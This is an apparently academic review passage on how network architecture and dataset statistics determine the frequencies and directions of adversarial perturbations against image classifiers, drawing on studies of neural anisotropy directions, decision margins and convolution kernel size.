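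A network can do well on photographs without preferring the frequencies that are strongest in them. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* tested a widely used convolutional diffusion model, the iDDPM U-Net, on 16×16 images that varied along a single direction. The network had trouble with low-frequency directions, where photographs have most of their strength, and did better with patterns confined to a small area. The result does not carry over directly to ResNet-18, because generating images favors different responses from classifying them, but it is a reason not to infer an architecture's preferred directions from its success on photographs.

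## What directional bias implies about adversarial perturbations

An architecture that learns some input directions more readily than others may also help determine which adversarial perturbations succeed. The argument has four steps:

1. A small perturbation changes the output most when it points along the input gradient.
2. Training gives a network a large gradient along the features it uses.
3. The architecture helps decide which features those are.
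4. The architecture therefore helps decide along which directions the network is fragile.

This conclusion is only about the directions of successful perturbations. It does not imply that a network with a stronger directional bias is easier to fool overall.

### From gradients to margins

For a linear classifier with score w · x, the gradient is w, and the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is parallel to w and has length |w · x|/‖w‖. A perturbation restricted to the direction of a unit vector u needs length |w · x|/|w · u|. This length is the margin along u, and for a fixed score it doubles when the slope |w · u| is halved.

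The link between a network's input gradients and its adversarial perturbations is weaker in practice. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) trained several types of network on CIFAR-10 and compared the frequencies in their input gradients with those in their adversarial perturbations. The rank correlations were only between 0.24 and 0.50, and at most 0.36 for linear networks. They note that an attack needs only enough features to change the network's answer. Their main attack also limited the change to each pixel, and under that limit the best perturbation of a linear classifier depends on the sign of each gradient entry but not on its size.

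Strong curvature can stop single-step adversarial perturbations from resembling the features a network uses. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) added a faint, class-specific pattern to every CIFAR-10 image. They then used adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images, with an attack that takes a single gradient-based step. At first, the perturbations partly matched the added patterns. Around the eighth epoch, the network suddenly lost all its robustness, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. After that, it classified images by the added patterns alone, but the single-step perturbations no longer resembled those patterns.

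The curvature of the loss had risen to about 100 times that of a network trained against a multi-step attack. With curvature this high, the gradient at an image describes the function only very close to that image. In normally trained networks, however, perturbations tend to align with the features that separate the classes.

### Margins and the features in the data

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and two colleagues, who also wrote the paper on NADs, measured margins along chosen directions by confining the DeepFool attack to one set of directions at a time. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network by a linear function to find a nearly minimal perturbation.

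Their first test used 100-dimensional data of the same form as D(v), with ε = 5 and σ = 1. They trained an MLP with ten hidden layers and, for comparison, logistic regression. The table shows the median margins.

| Directions open to the perturbation | MLP | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| v | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| all 99 directions perpendicular to v | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| three random directions perpendicular to v | 102 | 193 |
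| three random directions | 27.9 | 12.1 |

Both classifiers are most fragile along the one useful feature. The other margins are finite because a limited training set leaves the boundary slightly tilted. For logistic regression the ratio 2.5/38.3 corresponds to a tilt of about 4 degrees. (By the paper's formula, the margin along v should be about 5, so the researchers probably placed the classes 5 apart instead of 10. The comparison between directions is unaffected.)

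The last row shows that using random directions makes it harder to distinguish features from noise. Three random directions in a 100-dimensional space together contain about 17% of the length of v, so a flat boundary's margin within their span is nearly six times its margin along v.

Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins along the low-frequency directions of the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a basis of waves similar to the Fourier basis, and large margins along the high-frequency directions. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had more even margins across frequencies.

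One experiment tested whether useful features caused the small margins at high frequencies by removing those frequencies from CIFAR-10 and training DenseNet-121 on the filtered images. The network's margins at high frequencies became large. The same happened when a network already trained on the original images was trained for a few more epochs on the filtered ones. This is good causal evidence that a network is fragile along a set of directions because its training data contain useful features there.

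### What the architecture contributes to the margins

For each dataset, the margin curves looked similar across architectures, so the data must account for much of their shape. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this by reversing the order of the DCT frequencies in every image and training new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet the margins reversed too, so the small ones were now at high frequencies. They conclude that architecture alone does not explain the margins.

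The same test can show the architecture's contribution. Reversing the DCT coefficients preserves all lengths and angles, so a learning method that treats all directions alike would produce an exact mirror image of the original curve, but the measured curves did not match exactly.

The appendix of *Hold me tight!* reports accuracies that allow a more precise comparison. Robust accuracy in this table is the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack, with perturbations of length at most 1.

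| Network on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy, original → reversed | Robust accuracy, original → reversed |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.4% → 87.4% | 50.2% → 35.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% → 88.7% | 52.4% → 37.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.0% → 91.2% | 54.9% → 42.3% |

Reversal hardly affected ordinary accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points. Reversal doesn't change the length of any perturbation, so the likely cause is a mismatch between the architectures and the reversed images. The researchers did not tune the training settings for the reversed images, which could explain part of the drop. On MNIST, reversal changed robust accuracy by less than two points.

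Architectures trained on the same photographs can also differ in how much they depend on high frequencies. After training on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, VGG-19 classified 61% of the filtered images correctly, compared with 47% for ResNet-18 and 27% for DenseNet-121. Random differences between training runs may contribute to this spread.

### Adversarial training changes the fragile directions

Adversarial training can change a network's fragile directions without changing its architecture. It increased the margins most at high frequencies on all three datasets. This is surprising on CIFAR-10, because the perturbations used in training were almost entirely low-frequency. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, describes several studies that found adversarially trained networks more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations.

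A synthetic experiment in *Hold me tight!* shows how a small change to the data along one direction can greatly change the decision boundary in another. The inputs contained two features. A flat boundary could separate the classes along u₁, where ε set the size of the feature. The classes alternated along u₂ at positions ten units apart, so separating them took many parallel boundaries. An MLP used only the alternating feature when ε was below 0.2, but switched abruptly to the flat boundary when ε was above 0.5. It classified the test data perfectly in both cases.

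Just after the switch, a perturbation of about 0.5 along u₁ can change the MLP's prediction, although boundaries along u₂ could have given a margin of 5. An MLP has no preferred input directions, so directional bias cannot explain why the network relies on u₁ instead of u₂. A preference for simple boundaries can also make a network vulnerable to small perturbations.

### Two linear features and their margins

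The best evidence that directional bias itself affects the margin comes from an experiment with two linear features. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained networks on two-channel images. The first channel came from D(v₁) with ε = 1, and the second from D(v₂) with ε = 0.5. Both had noise with σ = 1, and either channel was enough to identify the class.

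When v₁ and v₂ were both early NADs, ResNet-18 used both features, much as a maximum-margin classifier would. When only one was early, the network often used only the feature along that direction, even if it was the weaker feature. When both were late, its test accuracy fell. An MLP classified the test images perfectly for every combination, and the tilt of its decision boundary did not appear to change.

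The cost of ignoring a feature follows from a short calculation. In the plane of the two features, the classes lie at (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). If the line perpendicular to the boundary makes an angle θ with v₁, the margin is

cos θ + 0.5 sin θ

This is largest when tan θ = 0.5, or θ = 26.6°, where it equals √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118.

| Features in use | Shortest perturbation | Margin along v₁ | Margin along v₂ |
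|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1.118 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| v₁ only | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| v₂ only | 0.5 | infinite | 0.5 |

Ignoring the weaker feature reduces the margin by 11%, and ignoring the stronger one reduces it by 55%. All three boundaries classify clean images perfectly, so their test accuracy would be the same. Moving v₁ and v₂ along the NAD ranking only rotates the data within each channel, so the best possible margin stays at 1.118.

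The margins in the table are for ideal flat boundaries. The paper reports accuracies and cross-sections of the boundaries but no measured margins. A real network also responds to some of the noise directions, which would usually make its shortest perturbation shorter than the table shows.

### Directions a network cannot learn

The waves a network learns worst in the Fourier accuracy maps tend to be poor targets for an adversarial attack. When a network cannot learn a direction, its output tends to change little along that direction, so its margin there is large. In the eight-sample pooling example, pooling removes the wave of frequency 4, so no perturbation along that wave can change the output.

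When a network fails on D(v) by memorizing noise, its boundary depends mostly on directions other than v, so a small perturbation along those directions is more likely to change its prediction. The network has a different weakness along v, where its prediction may stay the same even if moving along v changes the true class.

A direction that a network learns well is fragile only if the training data contain a useful feature along it, as the test with filtered images showed. The margin also depends on the size of the feature. In the table above, a network that uses only v₁ has twice the margin of one that uses only v₂.

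### A theorem for linear networks

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) prove a link between architecture and adversarial perturbations for linear networks in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*. They build on a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues that gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network leads to the classifier with the smallest sum of absolute Fourier coefficients. For a fully connected linear network, gradient descent leads to the classifier with the smallest Euclidean length.

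They combine this with a known result about pairs of norms, or measures of size. The classifier that is smallest in one norm withstands the largest perturbations, as measured by a matching norm called the dual. Euclidean length is its own dual. The dual of the sum of Fourier coefficients is the largest single coefficient. A linear convolutional network is therefore as robust as possible to perturbations that are limited in the strength of each wave.

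For example, suppose v₁ and v₂ are two waves in the same image, with features of size 1 and 0.5 as before. The fully connected network uses both waves, with weights in the ratio 1 to 0.5. The convolutional network minimizes |β₁| + |β₂| subject to β₁ + 0.5β₂ ≥ 1, so it uses only v₁. If the perturbation's overall length is limited, the fully connected network has the larger margin, 1.118 compared with 1. If the limit applies to each wave separately, the convolutional network can withstand a change of 1 in each wave, and the fully connected network only 1.25/1.5, or about 0.83.

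So even when both networks reach perfect accuracy, each network's architecture determines which kind of perturbation it resists best. But like Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem, the result covers only linear networks without pooling, which have no preference for particular frequencies.

### Local kernels and high-frequency perturbations

*Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of Ortega Caro and colleagues' study, compared adversarial attacks on convolutional networks with small kernels, convolutional networks with kernels as wide as the image, and locally connected networks. A locally connected layer processes small patches like a convolution but has separate weights at every position. For each network, the study measured the frequency below which half of the perturbation's energy lies.

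On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the street-number dataset SVHN, small kernels led to higher-frequency perturbations than image-wide kernels did. They also led to higher frequencies than locally connected layers, which process small patches but use different weights at each position, so the effect requires both small patches and shared weights. In tests with kernels from 3 to 32 pixels wide, the high-frequency share of the learned weights fell as the kernels grew, especially in deeper networks.

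They also hid a class signal in one frequency band of CIFAR-10 images. All the networks in this experiment were linear. With the signal at low frequencies, every type reached 100% test accuracy. With the signal at high frequencies, the networks with three hidden layers differed greatly:

| Type of network | No added signal | High-frequency signal |
|---|---|---|
| Small kernels | 42.5% | 98.5% |
| Locally connected | 42.2% | 54.7% |
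| Image-wide kernels | 40.1% | 41.0% |

This supports the claim that the architecture helps decide which features a network uses, and the attack results extend the claim to perturbations.

Results from vision transformers support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, Ortega Caro and colleagues compared transformers with a ResNet-18 whose training they had stopped at a similar accuracy, about 80%. The transformers' adversarial perturbations had lower frequencies, and removing weight sharing from the first layer lowered them further. Among pretrained ImageNet models, purely convolutional ones had the highest-frequency perturbations. That comparison is less controlled because pretrained models can differ in training as well as architecture.

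The proposed explanation is less convincing than the measurements. Caro and colleagues appeal to the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a narrow kernel must respond to a wide range of frequencies. They state as a theorem that smaller kernels concentrate more energy at high frequencies. But a wider range does not always mean more energy at high frequencies. For example, an eight-pixel kernel with alternating signs has all its energy at the highest frequency, and shrinking it to a single weight spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies. The explanation works only if a wide kernel would have learned mainly low frequencies, which is plausible for photographs.

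These findings also do not confirm the NAD ranking. Most of the convolutional networks whose NADs are known favor low frequencies overall, while Caro and colleagues found that convolutions shift perturbations toward high frequencies. Both results can be right, because NADs compare features of equal strength, and the features in photographs vary greatly in strength.

### Dataset statistics as a competing explanation

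Differences in feature strength can produce high-frequency adversarial perturbations even when the architecture has no directional bias. Suppose an image contains two independent features. The first has size 1 and noise with standard deviation 1. The second has size 0.1 and noise with standard deviation 0.1, so it is equally informative. The best linear classifier weights each feature by its size divided by its noise variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. A perturbation along the second feature therefore needs only a tenth of the length to change the output by the same amount. In photographs, high frequencies are much weaker than low ones, so a network that uses both may need to be more sensitive to high-frequency changes.

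Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset and are not inherently high or low. They point to large differences between models trained on CIFAR-10 and on datasets derived from ImageNet. This agrees with *Hold me tight!*, which found margins that were small mainly at low frequencies on ImageNet and more even across frequencies on CIFAR-10.

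The results of Caro and colleagues also depend on the dataset. They state in their abstract that the effect of convolutions holds regardless of the training data, but the pattern differed on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They attribute the difference to a lack of useful high-frequency features in those images, and an architecture can only favor features that the data contain.

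*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that both the dataset and the model's frequency bias shape adversarial perturbations. Models trained on CIFAR-10 were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while those trained on Tiny ImageNet were much more vulnerable to low ones. When a model drew more of its information from low frequencies, its perturbations also shifted toward them. The two causes together explain the evidence better than either does alone.

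### Moving the weak spots without removing them

Changing the directions in which a network is fragile does not necessarily make it more robust. In Ortega Caro and colleagues' experiments, the frequencies of the perturbations differed between architectures, but the attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for each one, including the vision transformers.

Adversarial perturbations can also work at frequencies other than those a particular attack happens to choose. Yin and colleagues found that removing high frequencies from the input does not make a network robust, and they expect low-frequency errors to be easy to find if one searches for them. Faghri and colleagues built an attack that controls the frequencies of its perturbations. It found both low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations against adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

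*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a shift in frequency can cause robustness. The study used convolutional networks previously trained to resemble activity in areas of the human visual cortex. Perturbations for the more robust networks had more energy in a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, and the rank correlation between robustness and energy in this band was 0.98 across the networks.

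They then trained new networks to depend on that band by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. Robustness did not improve and sometimes got worse, so the experiment did not support the causal link that the correlation had suggested. Steering networks toward low frequencies improved robustness only modestly, even though it shifted their perturbations far more than the brain-based training had.

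Perturbations can also work across architectures. Kouni and Perrakis (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, designed attacks based on structured frequency transforms and found them highly effective against architectures not used to create them. They describe the weaknesses as fundamental rather than architecture-specific. Such transfer limits how much an attack's success can depend on each network's own NADs. It does not rule out their influence, because networks trained on the same photographs learn many of the same features.

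### The missing test of NADs

In the broader impact statement of their 2020 paper on NADs, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues speculate that attackers might use NADs to strengthen evasion attacks, which alter inputs to a trained network, or backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger during training. They did not run any adversarial attacks. Their closest experiment, the CIFAR-10 marker, changed the training images and did not search for small perturbations that fool a trained network.

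The direct tests described here group perturbations by frequency, which only roughly approximates NADs that mix many frequencies, as ResNet-18's do. A more specific test would be to train two architectures on the same images, attack both, and measure how much of each network's perturbations lies along its own early NADs and along the other's. Repeating the test on randomly rotated images would help separate the architecture's influence from the photographs'. If NADs influence the perturbations, each network's perturbations should lie more along its own NADs than along the other's, with or without the rotation.
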